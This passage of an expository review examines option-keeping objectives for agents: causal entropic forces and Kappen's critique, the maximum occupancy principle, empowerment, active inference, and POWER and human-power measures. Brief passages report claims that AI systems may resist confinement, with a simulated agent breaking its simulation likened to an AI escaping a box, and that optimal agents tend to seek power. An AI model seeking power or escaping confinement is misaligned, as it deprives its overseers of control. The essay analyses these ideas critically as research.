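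Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Entropic Forces* lists one programmer's attempt to rebuild the particle-in-a-box experiment. The program does not reproduce the result reliably, but according to its documentation the cause is a coding error, so the attempt is little evidence either way.

### Kappen's objection

A more serious problem is that the force, as defined, may be zero. Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, considers systems that change in discrete steps, where each new state is the old state plus a predictable change plus random noise:

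xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + f(xₜ) + noise.

The effects of gravity and the pole's weight all belong to f. Because each step depends only on the present state, the path entropy equals the uncertainty of the first step plus the average uncertainty of each later step. In the corridor example, this sum was 0 + 1 + 0.5 bits.

If the noise follows a bell curve with variance ν, the entropy of one step is ½ ln(2πeν), which depends on the curve's width but not on its centre. The predictable change f only shifts the centre. So if the noise is equally strong in every state, each step adds the same amount to the path entropy. Every starting state then has the same path entropy, so the gradient is zero and there is no force.

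Once the starting state is fixed, each series of pushes produces exactly one path, and each path can come from only one series, so the entropy of the paths is just the entropy of the random pushes. It is therefore the same for an upright pole as for a hanging one, even though the same small pushes can leave the upright pole in a wider range of final positions. Similarly, an empowerment maximizer that senses a record of its own actions gets the same score in a sealed cell as in an open field.

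Wissner-Gross and Freer's formula also gives zero force when there are no walls. A push to the left and an equal push to the right are equally likely, so they get the same weight and cancel.

In continuous time, the problem is instead that the path entropy diverges as the time steps get shorter. The standard remedy is to use relative entropy, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference process that has the same noise but its own predictable change, g, in place of f. Kappen shows that the relative entropy depends on the average squared difference between f and g, scaled by the noise. It can vary from state to state, so its gradient could supply a force. But that force depends on g, which Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify. If g equals f, for instance, the relative entropy is zero everywhere and the force disappears again.

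### What else could produce the behaviour?

Kappen considers whether walls could make the path entropy vary. If a wall absorbs particles, some paths end there, and the entropy can be different near it. In that case, he says, the interaction with the walls would account for all of the behaviour. But the walls in the published examples are elastic, and he argues that a bounce only mirrors a path, which leaves the entropy unchanged.

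In the corridor, the walker's path entropy depends on what the record of a path contains. If it contains only positions, both outcomes of a coin flip at the wall look the same because of the bounce, and a walker at the end has 1.5 bits. If the record also includes each bounce, all eight paths are distinct, and the walker has 3 bits everywhere. If paths that would run through the wall don't count, a walker at the end has three of the eight left, which gives 1.58 bits if they are treated as equally likely.

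Kappen's argument matches the version that records each bounce. That version fits Wissner-Gross and Freer's definition of a path, which includes momentum as well as position, because a particle that has bounced generally passes a given point with a different momentum from one that came directly. But their derivation gives zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region, and a simulation that discarded such paths could produce a force away from the walls.

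The estimation method could also matter. Hornischer and colleagues use the spread of a path instead of its exact probability. A path that keeps hitting a wall is more compact than one in open space, so their estimate produces a push away from the wall even if the exact path entropy is the same everywhere. An agent following this estimate would maximize how far it might wander, which is a reasonable way to count options but differs from the definition.

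Hidden variables are another possible explanation. If the observed parts of a system depend on unobserved parts, the path entropy no longer splits into separate steps, and Kappen's proof doesn't apply. He allows that this might explain the tool-use and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle or the pole.

The simulations may well have behaved as Wissner-Gross and Freer report. But if Kappen is right, their definition doesn't explain this behavior, and anyone who wants to reuse the idea needs to know which additional ingredient produced it.

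### A law of nature or an objective?

Even with a definition that works, nothing in ordinary physics exerts this force. The jostled chain contracts because it actually passes through its many arrangements, whereas a particle doesn't pass through its many possible futures before it moves. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2013) called the physics "make-believe" in *The New Yorker*, pointing out that gas particles don't gather in the middle of a box and that no physical law lets an unaided cart balance a pole.

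The science writer Philip Ball at first objected to this criticism, having found the work interesting enough to write about it. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) admitted that he might have spoken too hastily. He still defended the physics, because physicists often ask what would happen if a system obeyed a different rule, and this helps them see which features of a phenomenon are essential. But he found the promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company, Entropica, over the top. The video claimed, for example, that the software could make money trading stocks, and Ball wondered whether the software had only done reasonably well in a simple market simulation.

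Ball considered the paper itself modest. This is too generous, since Wissner-Gross and Freer propose that their force might be the basis of a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour. Ball also quotes a reply from Davis, who thought the disagreement partly reflected their disciplines. Physicists may like a simple equation that produces something resembling intelligence, whereas psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care little about simplicity.

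Causal path entropy is best understood as an objective that someone has to build into a system. In the simulations, the software imposed it as what io9's reporter called an "artificial pressure". The 2013 paper describes how an agent might follow the objective by learning a model of its world and sampling future histories from it. Evolution could conceivably have given animals a similar objective, but the simulations provide no evidence that it did.

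The objective of keeping options open does not explain some intelligent choices. Marcus and Davis point out that an ape offered grapes and cucumbers takes the grapes, which it prefers, instead of waiting forever to keep its options open. People who marry deliberately restrict their options, and this does not make them unintelligent. A defender could say that eating the grapes or marrying opens up other options, but Marcus and Davis answer that the theory then needs a different account of what counts as an option in every case. This is a good objection to a universal theory of intelligence, but it does not rule out option-keeping as one useful objective among others.

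### Which comes first, intelligence or control?

Wissner-Gross went further in the press, saying that the effort to control the future comes before intelligence. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), he called his proposal "a grand unified theory of intelligence". He told io9 that AI systems may be fundamentally opposed to confinement, and gave the example of an agent on a pogo stick that had found a pattern of pushes that broke an earlier simulation. He likened this to an AI trying to break out of a box.

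Alex Turner, the first author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, thinks that Wissner-Gross has the causation backwards. He thinks intelligent behaviour often leads to keeping options open, because options help with most goals, but keeping options open need not lead to intelligent behaviour. He does find it plausible that people have heuristics that push them to maintain or increase their power. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard similarly treats options as a means. On his account, a utility-maximizing agent will increase its own future options and reduce its competitors', because both help it get more utility.

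One of Wissner-Gross's own examples supports Turner. Wissner-Gross told io9 that the best Go programs of the time chose the move that preserved the greatest fraction of possible wins. Such a program counts only the futures in which it wins, so it keeps options open for the sake of a goal, as Ben does when he fills his tank for the trip to his sister's.

The simulations don't show control-seeking coming before intelligence either. To calculate the force, a system must predict what would happen along many possible paths, and Inside Science reports that the proposal requires it to do so very quickly. In the cart experiment, the designers supplied this ability by simulating the cart and pole. The experiment therefore shows that an option-keeping objective can produce clever behaviour in a system that already predicts well.

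### Animal groups, chains and random walkers

Some later researchers kept the mathematics but dropped the idea that anything wants to keep its future options open. Mann and Garnett (2015), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, treat the principle as a description of the observer's ignorance, with every available future path considered equally likely. They see no clear reason why an individual animal or person would desire greater path entropy.

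In the simplest example, each agent in a group must choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to one, but the observer doesn't know which is which. If all five final options are equally likely, each agent has a 4/5 chance of choosing the door with four options. In a group of eight, the probability that all choose the same door is about 17%, compared with 0.8% if each agent tossed a fair coin. The group appears to stick together even though no agent attracts another.

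With a more general tree of future choices in which no branch dies out, Mann and Garnett derive a rule for the next individual. If n_A others have chosen A and n_B have chosen B, the probability of choosing A is

(n_A + 1)/(n_A + n_B + 2).

After three choices of A and one of B, this gives 2/3. The formula is a version of Weber's law, under which responses depend on proportions. Studies of insects, fish and people have found similar patterns, but Mann and Garnett acknowledge that other studies fit individual decisions better with more strongly nonlinear rules. Evidence for Weber's law also can't show that path entropy explains it, since other theories of social behaviour predict the same law.

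Hornischer and colleagues, by contrast, built agents that do calculate the force. They put 800 in a square area and varied how far the agents' sampled paths reached. With very short paths, the agents stayed scattered at random. As the paths grew longer, the agents formed short chains, then a labyrinth and finally a pattern of cells. Hornischer and colleagues explain that agents in a chain give up space along its length but gain open space on either side.

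Chains can also form without any such calculation. Andrecut (2025), in *Entropically Driven Agents*, simulated random walkers on a grid that move to empty neighbouring squares and stop while they touch at least two others. They gather into long chains without predicting anything or comparing futures. A connected cluster spans the grid once walkers occupy about 46% of the squares, compared with about 59% if they are placed at random and never move. Andrecut attributes this to an attractive entropic force, but the rule that makes walkers stop when they touch others already gives clusters a way to grow.

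## What does an agent do when it maximizes the variety of its future paths?

In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, random pushes varied a system's future paths. An agent could instead create this variety itself by choosing its actions unpredictably. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such variety is the goal of behaviour, and calls this the maximum occupancy principle. Under this principle, food and safety matter to an agent only because it needs them to keep moving.

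An empowerment maximizer seeks states from which it could do many things, even if it never does them. An occupancy maximizer is rewarded only for variety in what it actually does. Given Anna's car, it would keep driving to different places and fill up only so that it could carry on.

### The objective

In state s, the agent takes action a with probability π(a|s), and the world then moves to state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). The value of a state is

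V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ)],

where the sum runs over all future steps t, and E is the average over the paths that the agent's policy produces. H(A|sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action. H(S′|sₜ,aₜ) is the entropy of what happens next once the agent has acted. The weights α and β set how much each kind of variety counts. α has to be positive, but β can be zero.

Suppose an agent has four buttons, each with a fully predictable result, and presses them with equal probability. It gets 2 bits of action entropy per step and no state entropy. If it has only one button, which starts a fair coin toss, it gets no action entropy and 1 bit of state entropy per step. The single button gives no reward when β = 0, and half as much as the four buttons when α = β.

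Only the ratio of the weights α and β affects behaviour. For example, if β is zero, doubling α doubles every value and leaves the best policy unchanged. In a deterministic world β has no effect, because the current state and action determine the next state.

The best achievable value, V*, satisfies

V*(s) = α ln Σₐ exp{[β H(S′|s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′)] / α},

where the outer sum runs over the actions available in s, the inner sum runs over the next states, and all logarithms are natural. The optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to its term in the outer sum. To find V*, one starts with a guess, such as zero for every state, puts it into the right-hand side to get a better one, and repeats. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this always converges to the same answer.

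For example, let α = β = 1, and suppose that one action leads to either of two states with equal probability, while another always leads to a third state. If all three states have equally good futures, the first action's term is exp(ln 2) = 2 times the second's, so the agent takes the first action two thirds of the time. Every available action has a positive term, so the agent occasionally takes even the worst one.

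### Why entropy?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that entropy is the only reasonable measure of how much of path space an agent occupies. They assume that a transition with probability p brings a gain C(p) that depends only on p, is larger for rarer transitions and varies smoothly. They also require the expected gain from a two-step path to equal the sum of the expected gains from its two steps. If the steps have probabilities p and q, the path has probability pq, so C must satisfy C(pq) = C(p) + C(q). The only function that meets all the requirements is C(p) = −k ln p, with k positive, and its average is the entropy.

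The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the gain depends only on probability. Under this assumption, two paths that differ by a twitch are as distinct as two that end in different countries. Anyone who thinks dissimilar paths should count for more can reject it. The proof also treats an action and its result as a single event, which gives action entropy and state entropy equal weight. The option to choose their weights, α and β, separately is an addition to the proof's result, and most of the experiments use α = 1 and β = 0.

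### Three steps with a fatal action

Suppose an agent lives for at most three steps and has two harmless actions at each step, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible paths. With α = 1, β = 0 and no discounting, the agent maximizes entropy by choosing each action with probability one half, which makes all eight paths equally likely and gives 3 bits.

Now suppose that one of the two actions always ends the episode. Only four paths remain: the agent can die at the first, second or third step, or survive all three. Entropy is highest, at 2 bits, when these four paths are equally likely. Only one of them begins with the fatal action, so the agent takes that action first with probability 1/4. If it survives, it repeats the calculation with the paths that are left.

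| Steps left | Paths that begin with the fatal action | Paths that begin with the safe action | Probability of the fatal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Although the objective has no term for death, the agent mostly avoids dying because the safe action keeps more paths open. It becomes less careful towards the end because it has fewer paths left to lose. But paths that end in death also count towards the entropy, and an agent that never took the fatal action would have only one path and an entropy of zero. The entropy maximizer therefore survives all three steps with a probability of only 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4. That is twice the chance of an agent that chooses each action with equal probability, but an agent that maximized its chance of survival would survive for certain.

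With an unlimited future, the agent's caution depends on the discount factor γ and on how much it can do while staying alive. If it has one safe and one fatal action at every step, the recursion implies that it takes the fatal one with a probability of about 16% per step for γ = 0.9 and 3% for γ = 0.99. With two safe actions and one fatal one, the probability for γ = 0.99 falls below 1 in 10³⁰. An occupancy maximizer with a long horizon therefore risks death mainly where staying alive would leave it only one thing to do. An empowerment maximizer whose sensors distinguish life from death would always take the safe action, even if it had only one, because its empowerment would then be 1 bit while alive and zero when dead.

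All of this depends on how the designer models death. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give a dead agent a single action, doing nothing, so it gets no more entropy. If a dead agent could still choose between two commands that had no effect, it would get 1 bit per step, and the objective would give it no reason to avoid dying. Empowerment doesn't have this problem, because commands without effect carry no information about the future. For the same reason, if 99 of an agent's 100 actions have the same result, the agent has two options under empowerment but a hundred under action entropy.

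### Reinforcement learning without a reward

Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning trains agents to maximize

E Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(A|sₜ)],

where r is an ordinary reward and the entropy term is a bonus that encourages the agent to keep trying different actions. If r is zero everywhere, this is exactly the occupancy objective with β = 0, so the bonus could be a hidden source of option-keeping in agents that also have ordinary goals.

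Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues illustrate the connection with an agent that gets a reward for eating. When α is small, it eats as often as it can. As α grows, it eats less and behaves more like an occupancy maximizer. They then vary how much energy an occupancy maximizer can store when it gets no reward for food. It has to eat often if the store is small, but can mostly ignore food if the store is large. Plotting how often the agent eats against α gives a similar curve to plotting it against storage capacity, and they conclude that goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a reward. The curves at least show that you can't tell from how often an agent eats whether it values food for its own sake or as a means.

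Some algorithms use relative entropy instead, which rewards the agent for staying close to a default policy. This change removes the preference for open futures. If the default policy chooses uniformly among n available actions, the agent earns H(A|s) − ln n at each step. The maximum is zero whether n is 1 or 9, so a dead agent scores as well as a living one. In a simulation, an agent with this objective wandered at random and died quickly.

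### Finding food and escaping a cat

If every state offers the same number of actions and no action is fatal, an occupancy maximizer with β = 0 has no reason to prefer one state to another, much as in Kappen's objection to causal path entropy, so it walks at random. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues therefore studied worlds with walls, hunger and danger.

The first was a grid of four connected rooms, each with food in one corner. The agent could stay put or move in any of eight directions, except into a wall. Each step used one unit of energy from a store that held at most 100, and an agent died when its energy ran out. A random walker soon died. Another agent received a reward for staying alive and a tiny one for food, and acted at random 45% of the time so that it would live about as long as the occupancy maximizer. It spent most of its life around one food source.

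The occupancy maximizer built up its energy and travelled through all four rooms. When its energy ran low, it went to the food with little or no randomness, because other moves would have led to starvation. The block-world experiments with empowerment had left open whether an option-keeping agent would accumulate a resource. This agent accumulated energy, although its store had a fixed limit and it had no competitors for the food.

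In a variant, actions in one of the rooms had random results. An agent with β above zero is rewarded for this randomness even though it doesn't control it. Higher values of β drew the agent into the room. A discount rate closer to 1 kept it out more often, because it couldn't reliably reach food from there.

In another grid, the agent was a mouse and a cat chased it. The mouse had a home that the cat couldn't enter, but the only food was outside. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle, then ran to the unguarded food. It circled the obstacle about equally often in both directions, while an agent rewarded for staying alive circled clockwise up to 90% of the time. When the mouse had plenty of energy, it fled from the cat, but when it was close to starving, it risked capture to reach the food.

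### Dancing poles and walking robots

The earlier simulations of empowerment and causal entropic forces both brought a pole upright and kept it there. In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' simulation, the episode ended if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart reached either end of the track. The occupancy maximizer instead kept swinging the pole from side to side within these limits, and sometimes took the cart close to the end of the track. An agent rewarded for survival held the pole nearly upright, as far as possible from the angles that would end the episode.

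The researchers then made the motor unreliable on one half of the track. Agents with β = 0 avoided that half. Agents with β above zero spent more time there, which in some cases made their lives much shorter.

The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot with soft actor-critic, a standard entropy-regularized algorithm, and set the reward to zero. The episode ended if the robot's torso sank too low or rose too high. The robot learned to stay up, walk, and sometimes jump and spin, while robots rewarded for survival spent long periods in one place. When the researchers added an energy store and a food source some distance away, the occupancy maximizer walked directly to the food, then made random excursions from it.

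Occupancy maximizers stopped behaving randomly when randomness would have killed them, even though no one had given them the goal of eating or escaping. This result is more informative than the fact that they varied their actions, or that agents rewarded only for survival stayed where it was safe, since we would expect both behaviors from what the objectives reward.

In the last experiment, the agent shared a small grid with a pet that moved at random. The agent could use a lever to open a fence that otherwise confined the pet to one side. With β = 0, the fence was open about half of the time. With β = 1, the agent left it open nearly all the time. Using the lever took an extra action, so the agent gave up some of its own variety to increase the variety in the pet's position. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism, but the agent responds to the pet's unpredictability,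 not to what the pet wants. It would do the same for a toy that moved at random. If the pet always slept in one spot, the agent wouldn't have this reason to open the fence.

### Which agents settle down?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared their principle with empowerment and with active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. An active inference agent acts to bring about the states or observations it prefers while reducing its uncertainty. The version that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested minimizes expected free energy, which measures how far the agent's predicted future states diverge from the distribution it prefers.

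In the four rooms, an agent with even a slight preference for food squares settled at a food source. An empowerment maximizer that looked five steps ahead moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. With the cart, both agents kept the pole close to upright. Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023) had reported the same contrast in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, where only the occupancy maximizer kept exploring.

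An empowerment maximizer moves to the state with the highest score and stays there, because no other state scores higher. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define expected free energy as an average over the agent's possible actions, so the agent does best by always taking the best action, and it acts randomly only to break ties. They also prove that in a deterministic world with a discounted, endless future, an agent with equal preference for all living states behaves exactly like one that gets a reward of 1 for every step it survives.

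### Is it all constrained entropy maximization?

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy all favour variety but constrain it differently. Empowerment favours varied outcomes, provided the agent's actions determine them. Active inference favours varied states, provided they fit the agent's preferences and lead to predictable observations. Kiefer also cites a result by Tiomkin and colleagues that a generalized form of empowerment corresponds to a controlled version of Wissner-Gross and Freer's causal entropic forces if the agent acts only at the first step.

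The occupancy objective has no explicit constraint, but Kiefer argues that it has a hidden one. In a physically realistic model, a dying agent loses the boundary between itself and its surroundings, which increases entropy. An agent that maximizes entropy should therefore seek death. The simulated agents avoid it only because their designers distinguished actions from states in advance and treated death as having no variety.

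Kiefer is right that the agent's reason to survive comes from the designers' model, as the example of the dead agent with two useless commands also shows. But his point about physical entropy is weaker when β is zero, because a decaying body doesn't choose actions, so it adds nothing to the score. When β is positive, the strength of his point depends on which physical details the model includes in the state.

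The unifying account is also very broad, because an agent that maximizes an ordinary reward plus an entropy bonus can equally be described as maximizing entropy under the constraint that it collects enough reward. Whether the agent stays beside its food or roams depends on the constraint, so we can't predict it from the form of the objective alone.

Kiefer has further reservations about the experiments. With β = 0, they mostly tested action entropy alone. The agents could also see the whole state of the world, so active inference agents had no hidden facts to discover. He also disputes that such agents must settle on a single course of action, because a fuller version of active inference includes the entropy of the agent's policy.

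### Food that may not be there

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the occupancy principle to worlds the agent can't fully observe. The paper's agent lives on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Either source may be empty, and the agent can check a source only by standing on it. Otherwise it relies on a belief, the probability it assigns to the source being full.

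In one version, a full source has a 20% chance of emptying at each step, and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. An agent that leaves a full source therefore assigns a probability of 80% to it still being full after one step and 68% after two, approaching 50% as the agent stays away longer. The recursion for the value function is the same as before, except that the state now includes these beliefs.

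The occupancy maximizer travelled between the two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps. The active inference agent's behaviour depended on its inverse temperature, a number that sets how strongly it favours its best action. At a value of 10, it spent 99.8% of its time on a single source and lived for 4,883 steps on average. At 0.5, it explored most of the grid but lived for only 539 steps.

At 0.8, the active inference agent lived about as long as the occupancy maximizer and chose its actions about as randomly. But it made only 3.8 trips per thousand steps and stood on a food source 41% of the time, compared with 26% for the occupancy maximizer. A difference in randomness alone therefore can't explain the difference in movement. However, the active inference agents that settled beside one source lived longer than the occupancy maximizer.

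These numbers also depend on the active inference agent's penalty for dying. Its preferences imply a penalty of about 1,382, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set it to 100 because the higher value made the agent live far longer and behave almost deterministically. The empowerment maximizer in the same experiments stayed near one source, but its horizon was only five steps and the sources were eight steps apart. The occupancy maximizer's discount rate of 0.99 gave it an effective horizon of about a hundred steps. A longer horizon might have changed the empowerment maximizer's behaviour, but the researchers found that it required too much computation.

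The extension addresses Kiefer's objection about full observation, since the agent now gains information by visiting the food. It doesn't address his other objections to the occupancy experiments, because β is still zero and a dead agent still has only one action. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote accept that limiting a dead agent to one action implicitly plays the same role as a preference for survival in active inference.

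## Is having more options the same as having more power?

Option-keeping objectives score a state by the futures open from it, whether or not anyone would want them, whereas power is the ability to attain a wide range of goals. More options usually bring more power, since a driver who can reach more places can probably reach more of the places she wants to go. But a prisoner with a thousand books has many options and still can't do most of what people want to do. If more options almost always bring more power, an agent with an option-keeping objective is in effect a power-seeker. If they often don't, the agent may spend its effort on options that give it no power.

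### Averaging over goals

Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, is based on optimal value. For a reward function R, the optimal value V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy would collect from state s, so it indicates how well an agent in s could do at the goal R represents. Averaging V*(s) over many reward functions indicates how well the agent could do across many goals.

This average has two defects. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer influence. It also grows without limit as the discount rate γ approaches 1, because one point of reward per step adds up to 10 points at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The definition of POWER corrects both:

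POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over the chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state. The remaining rewards start one step later, and dividing by γ cancels that delay. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into a weighted average per step, so if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with states whose rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In a dead end, the agent gets the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2. In another state, the agent can stay or move to a second state and stay there, so it picks the higher of two random rewards, for an average of 2/3.

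In a third state, the agent can stay or visit a neighbouring state, but it has to come back after each visit. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent collects that reward only every other step. The state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. Its empowerment is 1 bit whether or not the agent can stay in the neighbouring state, because two states are within reach at every horizon.

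In the simplest worlds, POWER and empowerment rank states in the same order. An agent that can move immediately to any of n states, and stay there, has a POWER of n/(n + 1) and an empowerment of log₂ n. Both rise with n, but POWER levels off. Going from 9 states to 99 adds 3.46 bits of empowerment but only 0.09 of POWER, because the best of nine random rewards is already close to the maximum.

POWER also changes little between states that an agent can move between freely. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, walking five squares out of a corner can change POWER by at most 0.05. By contrast, leaving the corner of a large grid raises five-step empowerment from 4.39 to 5.93 bits. For a patient agent, large differences in POWER come from changes that it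 can't quickly reverse, such as falling into a trap.

### Counting where the agent ends up

Turner and colleagues describe two cases where they think empowerment gives the wrong answer. In one, a state's empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. This happens in a small world with a hall and two side rooms, where an agent that enters a room must return to the hall on the next step. From the hall, the agent could be in either room after one step, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After two steps it is back in the hall whatever it did, so its empowerment is zero. Empowerment keeps alternating between these values as the horizon grows, whereas the hall's POWER converges to 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

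Their other example compares two states with equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over what happens along the way. Suppose a traveller has lunch in one of two villages and then settles for good in one of two towns. In a country with two roads, the left village connects only to the left town, and the right village only to the right town. In a country with four roads, both villages connect to both towns. In either country, she has two possible locations after one step and two after any later step, so her empowerment is always 1 bit. But if she likes the left village and the right town, she can have both only in the country with four roads.

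With uniform random rewards and γ = 0.9, the starting point has a POWER of 0.67 with four roads and 0.65 with two. The gap is small because she spends only one step in a village and the rest of her life in a town. At γ = 0.5, the step in the village matters more, and the values are 0.67 and 0.62.

Turner and colleagues concede that an adjusted form of empowerment could handle such cases. They suggest measuring the capacity between an agent's actions and its whole trajectory, under policies that always take the same action in the same state. This works in both worlds described here. It would give the traveller 1 bit with two roads and 2 bits with four, and the agent in the hall 1 bit at any horizon. So the examples count against looking only at where the agent ends up, but they leave open whether counting trajectories would measure power.

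They still prefer POWER, because it builds on optimal value and uses the agent's own discount rate instead of an arbitrary horizon. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) repeats both examples and says that POWER "seems better" as a measure of an agent's power.

### Goals an agent could reach but wouldn't

POWER also gives odd results. It measures what an agent could achieve by following the best possible policy, and some possible policy picks next week's winning lottery numbers. It therefore credits an ordinary person with the power to win the lottery, which nobody would say they have.

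Turner and colleagues illustrate this with two rooms, each containing a vast number of buttons. In the left room, half of the buttons lead to one final state and half to another. In the right room, one button leads to a prize state, another to a different prize state, and all the rest to the same dull state. With uniform rewards and a patient agent, the right room has a POWER of 3/4 and the left room 2/3. But an agent that hasn't found the two special buttons has only one possible future in the right room, worth 1/2 on average, so the left room is better for that agent. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows. Under this version, an agent gains power by learning, even if nothing else in the world changes.

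Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build this limitation into their measure from the start. They want AI systems to look after people's power, so they need to know what a fallible person would achieve. For each goal g on a list of candidates, they define the capability C(g) as the probability that the person would reach g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Individual power is then

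I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all candidate goals. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty, and without a discount, has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ rewards reliability. Take a person who can choose between two certain successes, and another who has four goals but only a 50% chance at each. With ζ = 1, both have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham consider a natural choice, the person with two certain successes still has 1 bit and the other has none.

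They prove that individual power with ζ = 1 is at least as high as empowerment in a one-step choice if every outcome is a candidate goal and the person always takes the best action. For example, suppose two buttons each produce their own outcome 90% of the time and the other button's outcome 10%. Individual power is then log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, while empowerment is 0.53 bits.

The inequality can fail when people make mistakes. Suppose that each button on a panel leads to a different outcome, and that a person is ten times as likely to press the button for their goal as any one of the others. They press the right button 56% of the time when there are nine, but only 26% of the time when there are thirty. At ζ = 2, the extra buttons lower individual power from 1.47 to 0.98 bits. Empowerment rises from 3.17 to 4.91 bits, because it doesn't measure whether the person can find the right button.

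### From reaching goals to having influence

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) works out how reaching goals relates to influence in general. In its setup, a person has one of N equally likely goals, and an observer tries to infer which one by watching what happens. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and the trajectory, which is the average number of bits the observer learns about the goal.

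They then prove a chain of inequalities:

floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

The floor is a number calculated from individual power. It can't be individual power itself, which exceeds empowerment in the example with two unreliable buttons. Suppose that no trajectory satisfies two goals at once. If the person usually attains whichever goal they pursue, an observer can guess that the goal they reached was the one they wanted, and will usually be right. An observer who can usually guess right must have learned something from the trajectory. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says how much. If e is the highest error rate consistent with the person's individual power, goal revelation is at least

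log₂ N − H(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

where H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. With two goals that the person attains 90% of the time, e is 10% and the floor is 0.53 bits. If the person would attain their goals no more often than an observer could guess them at random, the floor is zero.

Goal revelation can't exceed directed information because the goal influences the world only through the person's actions. Directed information is the sum, over all steps, of how much the actions so far add to a prediction of the next state, given the earlier states. It counts only the influence of actions on later states, whereas ordinary mutual information would also include the influence of states on actions, since people react to what they see. Directed information equals goal revelation if the person has one fixed way of pursuing each goal. If they also vary their actions at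 random, it can be higher, because some of their influence then has nothing to do with the goal.

Directed information can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum directed information over all possible ways of acting, including the person's actual behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a broad form of empowerment here, which counts whole trajectories, much as Turner and colleagues suggested, and lets the person adjust each action to what has happened so far.

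Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted the paper and carried out the derivations under one author's direction. That is a reason to check the mathematics, but the chain relies on well-known inequalities, and the main counterexample requires only counting.

### The toggle board

The chain guarantees that someone who can reliably attain many distinct goals has a good deal of empowerment, but it doesn't guarantee the converse. To show how badly the converse can fail, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person who wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. There is also a board with seven toggle switches that don't affect any of the four goals. A robot decides whether the doors or the switches work.

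If the robot enables the switches and blocks the doors, then at each step the person can flip one of seven switches or wait. These eight choices over three steps give 8³ = 512 different trajectories, so the person has 9 bits of empowerment. But they can't achieve any of their goals. Whichever room they try to enter, they stay where they are, so an observer learns nothing about their goal.

If the robot enables the doors and freezes the switches, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or wait the whole time. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories, or about 3.70 bits of empowerment. The person can attain every goal with certainty, and an observer who sees which room they enter learns the 2 bits needed to identify the goal. Yet empowerment is 5.30 bits higher with the useless switches, and adding more switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

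This bears on the weak version of the claim that power-seekers keep options open. If options are distinguishable trajectories and power is the ability to enter the rooms, someone who swaps working switches for working doors gains power while their options fall from 512 to 13. A defender of the claim could reply that only the rooms the person can end up in should count as options. The doors would then offer more options than the switches, but only because the defender used the person's goals to decide what to count.

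Measures based on goals require a similar choice. Suppose that every combination of location and switch positions gets its own uniform random reward. A very patient person at the board could reach any of 128 switch settings and stay there, so their POWER would be close to 128/129, or 0.99. With working doors, they could stay in the starting place or one of four rooms, for a POWER of about 5/6, or 0.83. POWER would then also be higher for the switches. It would be higher for the doors only if the distribution of rewards reflected the fact that people care about rooms and not about switch settings. Individual power likewise depends on the list of candidate goals, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike empowerment, these measures can include information about what anyone might want, but whoever uses them has to supply it.

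### A rewired control panel

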